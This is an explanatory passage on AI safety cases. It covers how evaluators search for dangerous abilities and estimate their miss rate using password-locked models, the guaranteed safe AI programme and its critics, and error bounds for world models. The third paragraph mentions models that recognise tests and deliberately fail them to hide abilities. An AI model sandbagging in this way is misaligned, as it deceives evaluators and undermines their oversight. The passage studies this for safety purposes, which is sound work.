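Evaluators search for a dangerous ability by trying different prompts, tools and training methods. One success shows that the ability exists, just as one valid plan shows that a task has a solution, but the ability may still exist even if every attempt fails.

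Suppose each attempt an AI makes at an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Evaluators who make 100 attempts have a 90% chance of seeing only failures, but a criminal who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the AI needs a tool that the evaluators never provide, making more attempts won't help them find the attack.

The strength of the evidence depends on m, the chance that such a search misses an ability the AI has. The calculation is the same as for a planner's wrong reports that no plan exists. If the AI had a 30% chance of having the ability before testing and m is 20%, a failed search lowers that chance to about 8%. If m were 5%, it would fall to about 2%. Without an estimate of m, the evaluators can't calculate how much a failed search lowers the chance that the AI has the ability.

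Evaluators can estimate the miss rate m in the same way as testers who plant solutions in planning tasks. They can train models to hide an ability unless a password appears in the prompt, then ask another team to find the ability without the password. If the team succeeds with 19 of 20 models, the measured miss rate is 5%, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The estimate may also be too low for a model that recognises tests and deliberately fails them, because it could hide an ability in ways the trained models don't.

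A safety margin makes the argument stronger. If the AI fails at tasks much easier than the attack, it could carry out the attack only if the evaluators missed a way to improve its performance by much more than a slightly better prompt would. The margin shrinks as models improve and as people build better tools around them, so developers have to repeat the tests after release.

The argument is no longer available for some models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. For cyberattacks, a safety case for Astra therefore has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

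### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a programme for replacing evidence from failed searches with proofs. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the *verifier* provides assurance that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

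The plan claim for the warehouse robot already has this structure. The action list and its risk figures are the world model, the 1.5% limit is the specification, and the validator is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it need not be complete. Where possible, it should over-approximate these effects, as a monitor's model does. For the plan claim, a world model that contains all the hazards but lacks the door would be adequate. The options claim would need a world model that also contains every reasonable alternative, which the definition requires only if the specification refers to alternatives.

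The case for the programme is that a proof covers situations nobody tested and is no weaker if the AI is clever or behaves differently during tests. LeanPlan shows that proofs have also become much easier to produce.

Critics reply that producing proofs was never the main difficulty. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that most threats from AI are too complex to model usefully. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't make a proof from a wrong world model more reliable.

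The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) supports part of this criticism. It concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe. For example, a model that predicts 99.9% of a robot's movements correctly may make most of its errors when a person steps into the aisle. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, plan evaluation, the execution of actions or feedback, and they can persist when the model updates. This criticism applies most directly to learned world models, but a hand-written action list can also be wrong.

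Supporters propose to measure the model's error and include it in the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that build a world model suitable for formal proofs as they learn, and cites earlier work on models with a measurable error. Suppose that ε is the largest chance, at any step, that something happens which the model excludes. Over T steps, the chance that this happens at least once is at most Tε, so

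actual risk ≤ risk proved in the model + Tε

Suppose the risk limit is 0.5% and a proof shows that a 12-minute route has no collisions in a model with one step per second. The route has T = 720 steps, so ε, the probability per step of an event that the model excludes, has to be below about one in 144,000. To support this with 95% confidence, the robot would need to drive for about 432,000 seconds, or 120 hours, without such an event.

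Those 120 hours are equivalent to 600 trips. But 600 trips along the same route without a collision would show, with the same confidence, that the route's risk is below 0.5%, so the proof adds little for a single route. With the proof, however, the same measurements can support guarantees for many other routes, as long as these consist of similar steps in similar conditions. The measurements may not apply to a new route that passes a school entrance, for example.

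The specification can't be checked this way, because there is no separate record of everything people want to avoid. A limit on collisions doesn't rule out blocking a fire exit or crushing a parcel of medicine. People can add these outcomes once they think of them, but the proof doesn't reveal the ones they forget. In a safety case, a forgotten harm is another defeater that somebody has to find by looking outside the model.

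How much these objections matter depends on what the AI can affect. For aircraft on a collision course or a robot in an aisle, engineers can over-approximate the relevant motion and still approve useful actions. For an AI agent that can send messages to anyone, a world model that allowed for every possible human reaction would include some disastrous ones, so the verifier would reject almost every message. With a narrower model, the verifier would approve more messages, but the model would need assumptions about people's behaviour that nobody can prove. Developers can avoid some of these assumptions by running the agent on an isolated computer, where the world model has to describe only that computer, its connections and the people who use its output.
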